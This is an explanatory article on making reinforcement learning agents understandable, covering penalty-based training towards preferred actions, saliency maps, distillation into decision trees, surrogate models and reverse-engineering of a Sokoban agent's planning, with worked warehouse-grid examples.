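# Training reinforcement learning agents to behave in understandable ways

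## Reinforcement learning policies and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it for robots, games, recommender systems and investment portfolios. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for whatever the agent observes. In many current systems, a neural network stores this rule as a long list of numbers that are set by training and that hardly anyone can interpret. Some researchers train the agent as usual and analyse it afterwards. Others change the training so that the agent ends up with a trait they chose beforehand, such as a tendency towards certain actions, movement that people can anticipate, or a decision rule short enough to read.

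### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a warehouse floor with five columns and five rows. It can move one cell up, left or right, but never down. The top-left corner holds a charger and the top-right corner a loading dock. The robot's position is its *state* and each move is an *action*. Reaching the charger gives a *reward* of 10 and ends the episode; every other move gives a reward of 0. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, with later rewards counted for less. Here, each reward is multiplied by 0.9 for every move before it. The shortest route to the charger takes six moves, two left and four up, so its return is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90.

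*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the usual formal framework, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. In this framework, the value function Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For a robot that acts perfectly after its first move, Q at the start is 5.90 for both up and left. Moving right adds two moves, which lowers Q to 10 × 0.9⁷, or 4.78.

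The robot does not know these numbers at first. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects the estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor (0.9) and α the learning rate, the share of the error that one update corrects. If α is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero, the estimate for stepping up into the charger rises from 0 to 5 the first time the robot does it. On the next trip along the same route, the step before it leads to a step with an estimate of 5, so the earlier step's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Over repeated trips, value spreads backwards from the charger to the start.

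*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that problems of this kind always have at least one deterministic policy, with one fixed action per state, that achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. There may be many such policies. The robot can order its two left moves and four up moves in 15 ways, all with the same return. A designer who cares which route the robot takes can choose any of the 15 without lowering the return, but requiring a trait that none of them has would lower it.

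### Why a network is hard to read

On the grid, a table of 75 numbers, one for each of three actions in each of 25 cells, holds the whole policy. To read it, a person finds the robot's cell and picks the action with the highest number. A robot that steers by camera has too many states for a table, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the Q values or the action probabilities. The network passes its input through layers of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts all the weights together to raise the return. A person usually can't point to a single weight as the rule for turning left at the wall.

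Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the difficulty is that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. They add that two networks can behave identically even though one relies on features that hold up in other settings and the other on a brittle shortcut. One warehouse network might steer by the charger itself and another by a stain on the floor that lay beside the charger throughout training, and the two would behave alike until somebody moved the charger.

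Reading a network's internals is possible but laborious. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding a number for every square of the board, and the researchers inspected every channel. They found that 59 of them held pieces of a plan. A high number at a square meant that a box or the agent would later leave that square in the direction the channel represented. To check this, they wiped what those channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the plan channels, to make the numbers equal, reduced it by 41.3%. This suggests that the labels are meaningful. But even for a puzzle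 with four moves and exact rules, 21 channels remained unlabelled, and the researchers call their work a partial reverse-engineering.

### Computing the action, anticipating it, seeing the goal

One way to understand the robot is to know how its policy computes an action. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict test for this called *simulatability*. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Even models with a reputation for clarity can fail this test. A decision tree answers through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and although one answer may need only a few of them, the whole tree can be enormous. Lipton concluded that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

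A warehouse worker may care less about the robot's calculation than about whether it keeps to the middle aisle or where it will be in three moves. The first question is about a trait, something the robot tends to do, and the second is about *predictability*. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, define predictability as a person's ability to foresee how a partly observed course of action will continue.

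A bystander who has never seen the robot before has to work out where it is going. *Legibility* is the ease with which an observer can infer an agent's goal, or its policy, from its actions. It can conflict with predictability. When two targets are close together, an observer who knows the goal would expect a straight path to it, but most of that path is consistent with either target. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts the straight path with one that swerves early, which is longer but reveals the goal sooner.

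An agent can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. For example, the robot could roll a die for each move below the top row, going left on a 1 or 2, right on a 3 or 4, and up on a 5 or 6, then walk left to the charger once it reaches the top row. A person could easily simulate this policy and work out the probability of every move, but could not predict the robot's route or tell, before it reaches the top row, that it is heading for the charger.

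Suppose the robot is now controlled by a neural network and serves both corners, depending on the order it receives. It always drives up the middle aisle and turns only at the top. After a week, the staff know its first four moves. They cannot trace the calculation behind those moves, so they don't know what the robot will do when someone leaves a pallet in the aisle. A visitor cannot tell which corner it is heading for until the fifth move.

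With different training, the same network might always take its first step towards the side where its goal lies, then vary its route among the five shortest ones that remain. The visitor would know the destination after one move, but the staff would no longer know which cells to keep clear, and the network's calculation would be just as hard to understand.

In research on planning, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, add *explicability*, the degree to which a plan matches what the observer expected. In their example, a robot takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The detour is sensible, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who has not thought about the arm. All of these properties except simulatability depend on what the observer believes. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot whose path rules out fetching the mail. An observer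 who thinks the robot's only errands are fetching mail and coffee can infer that it is fetching coffee, but one who remembers that it also empties the bins learns much less.

### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Researchers have not settled on terms for these distinctions. In *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation on training agents to favour chosen actions, Maree (2023) starts from the definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. That definition requires an explanation to be both an accurate stand-in for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. Maree drops the human audience, arguing that it hinders measuring and comparing explanations. Explainability then means a symbolic representation of a model's predictions, and interpretability means the tools people need to reason about the model's behaviour. Maree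 acknowledges in a footnote that most authors use the two words interchangeably, and uses "explainability" for both when classifying other people's methods.

Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, use "interpretable" as it is used in explainable planning, the study of plans and movements that people can follow. They say that in machine learning the word generally means that an expert can inspect the mechanism and understand its decisions. Such inspection is of little use to someone working beside a robot in real time, so they call behaviour interpretable when an observer can easily discern the agent's intention. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, treat interpretability as a property of the model and explainability as an operation that someone performs afterwards using a proxy. Saulières, after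 reviewing more than 250 papers, reports no consensus on how to classify them and uses "explanation" for both approaches, conceding that this is an abuse of language. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the field's biggest challenge.

The choice of definition affects which agents count as interpretable. The robot that keeps to the middle aisle has a fair claim to be interpretable by Maree's definition, because its designers can state its habit and reason from it. An expert who examines the network's internals would disagree, and so would Persiani and Hellström's observer, who learns the destination only at the fifth move. Calling an agent interpretable is therefore of little use to a reader without also stating who is supposed to understand what about it.

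It is easier to divide the methods by when they make a policy understandable. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced after training by analysing the agent, for example a map of the parts of an image that most affected its choice, or a small decision tree that imitates the network. *Built-in interpretability*, or intrinsic interpretability in the literature, comes from the way engineers trained or structured the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Puiutta and Veith, judged the post-hoc approach easier but less accurate, since simplifying a finished model takes less work than developing a simple one. Training for a trait fits this division imperfectly. It builds the trait into the agent's behaviour, but the network is no more readable inside than any other, and Saulières reserves "intrinsic" for policies that people can interpret by their form, such as a set of rules.

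### Putting a trait into the objective

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The commonest way to add a trait is *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the desired property:

J(π) = expected return − λ × penalty(π)

The symbol π stands for the policy, and λ is a number the designers choose that sets how much return each unit of penalty subtracts. Suppose they want the robot to make its first move to the right, away from a busy doorway, and set a penalty of 1 for any route that starts otherwise. A shortest route then scores 5.90 − λ and the detour scores 4.78. Training favours the detour once λ exceeds 1.12; below that, the robot takes the penalty and goes past the doorway. The penalty discourages such routes without forbidding them, and whether it works depends on rewards that the designers may not know in advance.

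*A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) uses the same form, with a convex function as the penalty. A penalty can also depend on the policy's probabilities, not only on the route the robot took. Most penalties of this kind use one or both of two quantities.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a choice is. For action probabilities π(a), it is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a), in bits. If the robot at the start goes up with probability 0.5, left with probability 0.5 and right never, its entropy is 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. If it always goes up, the entropy is 0. If it chooses evenly among the three actions, the entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, which is the maximum for three actions.

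*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how far one distribution departs from another, and is defined as D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log₂ [π(a)/π₀(a)]. Suppose π₀ is a *prior action distribution*, meaning action probabilities that designers specify in advance, with 0.5 for up, 0.25 for left and 0.25 for right. If π is the policy of the robot that goes up or left with probability 0.5 each, up contributes 0.5 × log₂ 1 = 0, left contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 and right contributes nothing, so the divergence is 0.5 bits. The order of the distributions matters. Swapping them makes the divergence infinite, because moving right has probability 0.25 under π₀ but zero under the robot's policy.

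The two measures are closely related. If the prior gives all three actions equal probability, the same robot's divergence is 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 bits, which is the amount by which its entropy falls short of the maximum. Maree explains that penalising this shortfall, a standard technique, makes the agent try more varied actions while it learns, which is the opposite of making it predictable. Maree's method replaces the even prior with one that describes a desired behaviour. Other researchers penalise uncertainty about the agent's next state, or the chance that an observer will mistake its goal.

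A computer can calculate all of these penalties during training, but a low final value does not show that the warehouse staff, who never see it, understand the agent. Researchers therefore need to find out whether people understand an agent with a trained-in trait better than they understand an ordinary agent that is explained to them afterwards. They also need to find out which traits training can reliably instil, and how to verify that an agent still has them in situations it did not meet in training.

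## Explaining a policy after training

People often want to understand a policy that already exists. It may have taken weeks to train, or a supplier may have delivered it without the means to retrain it. Post-hoc methods explain such a policy without changing it, so the agent loses no return. They also don't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. By contrast, designers who train a robot to keep to the middle aisle must choose that behavior beforehand, and they learn nothing from this about the robot's other habits.

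Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an unintended habit in agents that had learned a version of the video game Pong with two balls, only one of which earned any reward. They measured which parts of the screen affected the agents' choices and found that the unrewarded ball still had some influence. They then ran 100 trials in which the agents could play one ball or the other, and the agents sometimes went for the unrewarded one. The scores alone might never have revealed this behaviour.

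### Importance maps

Beylier and colleagues started from importance maps, or saliency maps, which colour an image according to how much each part affects the agent's choice. For a robot that steers by camera, a researcher can blur a small patch of one image, feed the result to the network and record how much the action scores change. Doing this for every patch gives a heatmap that is bright where blurring changed the scores a lot. Other methods calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, cover whole objects with the background colour, or trace a score back through the layers and divide it among the pixels.

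A bright patch on an importance map means that changing those pixels changes the network's output. It doesn't show what the network uses the pixels for, and researchers have often guessed. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on importance maps. In 40 of them, the researchers proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 claims.

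Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims in rebuilt Atari games whose contents they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. The maps light up at the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the bright spot faded in some positions and grew stronger in others. That should not happen if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general.

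In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, yet the maps stayed almost the same. The agent evidently depended on the displayed score, but the maps didn't show which changes would reduce its reward. Enemies also seemed to grow brighter as they came closer, but measurements found at best a very weak link between brightness and distance. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be confirmed by experiment.

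Beylier and colleagues followed that advice. They added up the importance of all the pixels in each object, averaged the totals over 50 images instead of interpreting single frames, and tracked the averages through training. In Breakout, the bricks ended up accounting for about 60% of the importance in agents trained with DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, or a variant of it, and about 20% in agents trained with two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly. The researchers then recoloured the bricks. The agents that relied on the bricks lost nearly all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display affected none of the agents.

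Three other ways of computing the maps gave the same pattern. So importance maps can point to a real weakness, although the recolouring was needed to establish it. The method also requires someone to list the objects first. If a warehouse robot steered by a stain on the floor, the totals would not show this unless the stain was on the list.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the policy chooses actions. Nobody has an independent account of how a neural network chooses, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common test is to remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. The explanation is judged more faithful if the fall is larger. Atrey and colleagues point out that altering pixels in this way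 can produce images the game would never generate, and the network's response to those may mean little.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can disagree. Suppose a robot stops because two sensors both detect a pallet, and either would be enough. An explanation that names only the left sensor does well if the tester switches off the other one, since the robot still stops. It does badly if the tester switches off the left sensor, because the robot stops even without it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which deals with explanations of single outputs in general, shows that common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

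Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, suggest testing explanation methods on a complicated system whose workings are fully known. Neuroscientists had already tried their standard techniques on the type of processor inside the Atari 2600 console, and even with complete data they failed to recover how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the whole console as a program that sensitivity-based methods can analyse, and it matches an established emulator pixel for pixel on all 64 games they tested. Researchers can now compare a sensitivity map with the code that produced the picture, which Maier and colleagues have so far demonstrated on the path from joystick to screen. However, only the console's workings are known, and an agent that plays on it is still just as opaque.

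### Copying the policy into a tree

*Distillation* trains a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network. The obvious method fits the tree to states and actions recorded from the network, so the tree learns only from states that the network reaches. After one wrong move, the tree may be in a state it has no examples of, which makes another mistake more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that if a student errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its performance over T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to T²ε. By their formula for a task in which each prediction builds on the previous one, a student that errs 1% of the time when it works from correct histories makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it works from its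 own predictions, compared with one if its errors were independent.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the expert act, and record each state with the expert's action.
2. Fit the student to these examples.
3. Let the student act, and ask the expert what it would have done in every state the student reaches.
4. Add the answers to the earlier examples, refit the student to all of them, and return to step 3.

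After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the student that does best in validation. That student's training data includes the situations its own mistakes led to and the expert's actions for recovering from them.

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally serious. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this in an algorithm called VIPER, which fits decision trees. Before each refit, VIPER draws a new sample of the examples in which a state appears more often the more depends on it. The weight is the difference between the value of the expert's action and the value of the worst one:

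weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

At the start of the warehouse grid, the best first move has a value of 5.90 and the worst 4.78, so the weight is their difference, 1.12. In the cell to the right of the charger, the values are 10 and 8.1 and the weight is 1.9, so a wrong move there counts more when the tree is trained.

In Atari Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers such as the ball's position and speed, VIPER produced a decision tree of 769 nodes that achieved the maximum score, as the network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. A three-node tree was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A person can easily read a three-node tree, but hardly anyone could follow one with 9,757 nodes, so it is little easier to understand than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies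 for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so smaller trees could perform as well.

### What an agreement score leaves out

People usually judge a surrogate, the simpler policy that stands in for the network, by its *fidelity*, or how often it agrees with the network. If errors were independent, a surrogate with 95% fidelity would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of agreeing at every step of a 100-step episode. To match every step in 95% of such episodes, it would need a fidelity of about 99.95%.

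Errors in sequential tasks tend to come in runs, because each action helps determine the next state. A surrogate that chooses the same action as the network 95% of the time could match it perfectly in 95 episodes out of 100 and get every move wrong in the other five, or its errors could be spread out so that almost no episode matches throughout.

The measured agreement between a network and its surrogate also depends on which policy's states the researcher counts. Suppose the warehouse network drives up to the top row and then left to the charger, while its surrogate drives left to the wall and then up. Both need six moves and earn 5.90. The two policies agree on two of six moves in the cells that the network visits, and on four of six in the cells that the surrogate visits.

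Agreement also doesn't measure how much reward each mistake loses. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case, which can be pictured as a corridor with 20 cells on either side of the starting point. A door in the 19th cell on the left leads to a reward of 63, and the last cell on the right gives slightly less. The expert walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the expert in 20 of the 21 cells it visits (95%), but it misses the door and gets no reward. A student that always walks right agrees in only one of 21 cells but gets almost as much reward as the expert.

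Fidelity should thus be reported together with return, but even two policies with perfect returns can behave differently. In a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues distilled a network into a decision tree of 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in 50 test games. An automated solver then found a case near the edge of the screen in which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, but anyone using the tree to explain the network would have concluded that it did.

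Bastani and colleagues instead wanted to run the tree in place of the network. Its fidelity to the network then hardly matters, because the tree is the policy. They fixed the fault by adding one node at the top of the tree.

### Surrogates since 2025

DAgger and VIPER need an expert that can supply actions for new states, but sometimes only records of its past actions are available. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fit a simple policy, such as a linear one, to a fixed set of records. Their motivating example is a trading agent that makes most of its profit from a few large price movements. On most days, whether it buys makes little difference. A simple policy cannot copy every decision, so it should prioritize the ones made during those large movements.

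The method therefore rewards the student for choosing actions with a high *advantage*, which is the extra return an action brings compared with the expert's usual behaviour in that state. It also penalises differences between the student's and the expert's action probabilities. Dispoto and colleagues derive this objective from an upper limit on how much return the student can lose relative to the expert, and they report better results than plain imitation on some tasks, including trading. The limit is loose because it multiplies the squared difference between the policies by γ/(2(1 − γ)³), which is 450 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. It therefore guarantees little unless the student matches the expert very closely everywhere.

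*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) approximates a trained agent's policy with a simpler surrogate, which divides the state space into regions and gives each its own linear formula. The algorithm starts with one formula for the whole state space. It then looks for states that are far from the centre of their region and where the formula's action has a low value, according to the value estimates the original agent learned in training. It groups these states into clusters, makes each cluster the centre of a new region and fits the formulas again. A person can work out what the surrogate will do in a given state by finding the nearest centre and applying its formula.

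Deproost and colleagues report that the algorithm preserves most of the original policy's quality with a reasonable number of formulas. One weakness is that it ranks states by the value of the action, whereas VIPER ranks them by how much the choice of action matters. The algorithm can therefore add a new region for a state that is bad whatever the agent does, which improves nothing.

A surrogate can also consist of logical rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vocabulary that people supply, which for a warehouse robot might include "shelf ahead" or "carrying goods". A program then searches for rules in this vocabulary that account for the agent's recorded choices. The researchers measure how often the rules for each action match what the agent does, and how much the rules change during training.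 This can reveal a change of strategy that does not affect the return. However, relying on a supplied vocabulary loses some of the open-endedness that makes post-hoc analysis attractive, because the rules cannot describe a habit that the vocabulary cannot express.

Fidelity may depend on how engineers built the agent. *xSRL* (2024) describes a system that explains an agent's actions by estimating how risky they are and how much they help with the task. Among agents with an added safety mechanism, a design with a separate safety policy gave the most accurate risk estimates, but their normalised error was still 33.2%. *xSRL* recommends such designs partly because they are easier to explain, though this doesn't help someone whose agent is already finished.

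### Summaries of behaviour

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and selects episodes for people to watch. An early method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks out important states and shows what the agent did just before and after each. One way to measure a state's importance is by the gap in value between the best and worst available actions, which VIPER also uses. For the warehouse robot, such a summary would skip the long empty aisles and show the near misses. It can only include situations that came up, so it would not prepare the staff for what the robot does the first time a pallet is left in the aisle.

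In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to measure how each kind of behaviour contributes to a simulated robot's two competing objectives, such as running fast and saving energy. They cut recorded episodes into overlapping 20-step pieces and group similar ones, so that long leaps might form one group and short strides another. They then train one model to imitate the agent using all the pieces, and several more with a different group left out each time. If the model trained without the leaps is slower but uses less energy, the leaps probably increase the agent's speed and energy use.

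Rajapakse and colleagues warn that if results worsen on both objectives, the cause may simply be poorer training data. The comparison is also between imitators, so it applies to the original agent only to the extent that the imitators resemble it.

### Recovering a plan from inside a network

Reverse engineering examines the network's own computation instead of a stand-in. Its best-developed example is the Sokoban agent in which Taufeeque and colleagues found channels that hold pieces of a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had studied a network of the same design to find out whether it planned, even though its training included no model of the game and no instruction to plan.

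The researchers began with *probes*, small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, a probe took the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own movements. All did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the answers itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was refining a plan.

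A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the agent's plan. They designed puzzles with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with "never goes here" to the network's activations for the short route, and the pattern for going along the long route to the activations at its start. With this edit in the last layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Editing the route of a box in the same layer worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns, but in the first layer the box edit worked in only 56.2%.

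Taufeeque and colleagues then found that the network builds the plan by starting short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets. Sets of weights extend these pieces square by square until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can take its place. When two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

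They could also redirect the agent by editing the channels directly. This worked in 86.3% of trials for the channels that track boxes and 53.2% for those that track the agent, compared with 82.5% and 20.7%, respectively, for edits based on probes. The channels that track the agent matter only when it is not pushing a box. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board after training only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks that they had trained separately.

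The researchers found no sign that the path channels keep track of a route's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 of reward for each step in training. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the growing path connects sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. It is hard to imagine anyone specifying this mechanism in advance, and a person watching the agent play would see only a preference for short routes.

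### Observation and intervention

A common objection to post-hoc analysis is that it only records what an agent did in the situations someone examined, so it cannot guarantee how the agent will behave in others. This objection is valid for summaries of behaviour and untested importance maps. It also applies to proofs about a decision tree distilled from the agent's network, unless the tree replaces the network.

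The best of this work provides experimental evidence for its explanations. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, and the Sokoban researchers rewrote the plan. Both changed a supposed cause and saw the predicted effect, and the 40-by-40 puzzle extends the evidence well beyond the conditions of training. The evidence is still not a guarantee, because the edits failed in some trials, part of the network remains unexplained, and a success rate on sampled puzzles does not rule out a rare failure elsewhere.

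Sokoban is also unusually convenient to study. The network stores its numbers in the same layout as the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a given square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Even a good analysis comes after the agent has learned its behavior, so designers who dislike what they find must still edit the weights or retrain the agent with a different objective.

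## Training an agent towards preferred actions

Designers who know what behaviour they want can build it into the training objective from the start. A delivery company, for example, might want its vans to avoid left turns, because in a country that drives on the right a left turn usually means crossing oncoming traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Your Way* (Maree and Omlin, 2022) proposed specifying how often an agent should take each action and penalising it during training for departing from those frequencies. Maree and Omlin later called this affinity-based reinforcement learning, where an affinity is a built-in preference for certain actions.

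One advantage they see over post-hoc analysis is that the designers know the preference before training begins. The resulting description is also short, and a person who has never heard of a neural network can understand one like "It prefers right turns". How good the description is depends on how much of the behaviour it covers and how firmly training enforces it.

### The penalty

The designers begin with a prior action distribution, written as a list. For a navigating agent, [0, 0.6, 0.4] asks for no left turns, going straight 60% of the time and turning right 40% of the time. The list is the same in every state, so nobody has to work out what the agent should do at each junction. The agent then maximises

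J = expected return − λL, where L = (1/M) Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)]²

Here M is the number of actions, π(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, and π₀(a) is the probability in the prior. An agent that chooses evenly among the three actions differs from the prior by 0.33, −0.27 and −0.07, which makes L about 0.06. Maree and Omlin set λ to 2, so this agent's penalty would be about 0.12.

KL regularisation can pull the agent towards any prior distribution over actions. Entropy regularisation is the special case in which the prior gives every action equal probability. Earlier researchers let the prior vary with the state and used it to speed up learning, and developers of language models use a KL penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. Maree and Omlin use the prior to describe how they want the agent to behave, and keep it simple enough for a non-expert to read.

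They also replace the KL divergence with a squared difference. If the prior gives left turns zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite for any policy with a nonzero chance of turning left, while the squared difference stays small. An agent whose average action frequencies are [0.1, 0.55, 0.35] turns left one time in ten, and its penalty at λ = 2 is only 0.01. If left turns increase its reward by more than that, training will favour them, so the prior discourages left turns but doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

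Maree and Omlin's objective and the entropy-regularised one use different penalty functions, so a result proved for one doesn't automatically hold for the other. With a uniform prior, both penalties are lowest when the agent chooses every action with equal probability, but that isn't enough to show, as Maree and Omlin say, that their objective is a special case of the entropy-regularised one and follows from the same derivation.

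### How the actor and critic learn

The training algorithm is a version of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which uses two neural networks. The *actor* takes an observation and puts out one number per action, and in this version the numbers add up to 1. The *critic* estimates Q for a given observation and action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, with some random noise added to the actor's output so that it explores. It stores each observation, action, reward and next observation in a buffer that holds 2,048 steps.
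2. The algorithm draws 256 stored steps at random. For each, it computes a target like the one in Q-learning, r + γQ′(o′, μ′(o′)), except that the actor's choice at the next observation o′ takes the place of the best action. It then adjusts the critic to bring its estimates closer to these targets.
3. It adjusts the actor to raise the critic's average estimate for the actor's own choices, minus λL.
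4. Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor, which keep the targets from jumping about. The algorithm moves each copy 6% of the way towards the current network.

If there are several agents, each has its own actor and prior, and each agent's critic takes all the agents' actions into account.

The penalty appears only in the third step. The critic learns from rewards alone, so its estimates leave out any penalties the agent will incur later. Training balances the return from a left turn against the penalty for that turn, but it gives the actor no incentive to choose a road that will need fewer left turns later.

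### A penalty on each state or on the average

The formula does not specify which probabilities π(a) stands for. In the paper's final equation, Maree and Omlin compare the prior with the actor's output for a single observation. In their pseudocode, a bar over the actor's output indicates that they first average it over the batch of 256 steps, but Maree reprints the pseudocode in the dissertation without the bar.

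The two versions reward different behaviour. An agent might go straight with certainty in 60% of states and turn right with certainty in the other 40%. Its average frequencies match the prior, so a penalty on the average is 0. If the penalty applies to each state, it is (0² + 0.4² + 0.4²)/3, or about 0.107, where the agent goes straight, and (0² + 0.6² + 0.6²)/3, or 0.24, where it turns right. The mean over all states is 0.6 × 0.107 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.16, or 0.32 after multiplying by λ.

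An agent could avoid the per-state penalty entirely only by choosing at random at every junction, going straight with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, even where one of these is clearly wrong, which no delivery company would want. A penalty on the average lets the agent turn where turning is useful, which seems closer to what people mean when they say that a driver prefers right turns.

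The averaged version has a loophole, however. Suppose the agent turns left with frequency p and reduces its other two actions equally. At λ = 2, the penalty is then p², so occasional left turns are barely penalized, and even an agent that turns left a quarter of the time receives a penalty of only about 0.06. Training would tend to place these turns where they add the most reward, which might be exactly the busy junctions the designers had in mind. The per-state version is stricter. After multiplying by λ, the penalty for turning left with certainty is 1.01, compared with 0.21 for going straight, although a large enough reward would still outweigh the difference.

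In either version, an observer can learn little about the agent's next move from the prior, because it doesn't specify when the agent turns. An observer who knows that the agent matches [0, 0.6, 0.4] and always guesses "straight" will be right 60% of the time.

### Right turns on a small grid

Maree and Omlin tested the method on a six-by-six grid. The destination is random in each episode, but the agent always starts from the same cell on the edge. It can turn left, go straight or turn right, and the episode ends when it reaches the destination or after 50 steps. In one experiment, a single agent had the prior [0, 0.6, 0.4]. In another, two agents shared the grid, one with that prior and one with its mirror image, [0.4, 0.6, 0], which favors left turns over right turns.

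The paper shows three routes taken by the single agent. When the destination is to its left, the agent reaches it by making a series of right turns. When the destination is straight ahead, the agent doesn't turn, and when it is to the right, the agent turns right. Four more plots show the pair of agents. In one, both destinations are on the left, and the left-turning agent drives there directly while the other circles around to the right. Maree and Omlin conclude that the agents consistently took the shortest routes their preferences allowed.

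The paper reports only a curve of returns during a typical training run of 3,000 iterations, which rises steadily. It doesn't report how often the agents turned left over many episodes, how closely the frequencies matched the priors, or how many episodes ended at the destination. It also has no comparison agent trained without the penalty. The plots show that training can produce an agent that circles round to the right, but they don't establish that it never turns left, although the grid is small enough to check every case.

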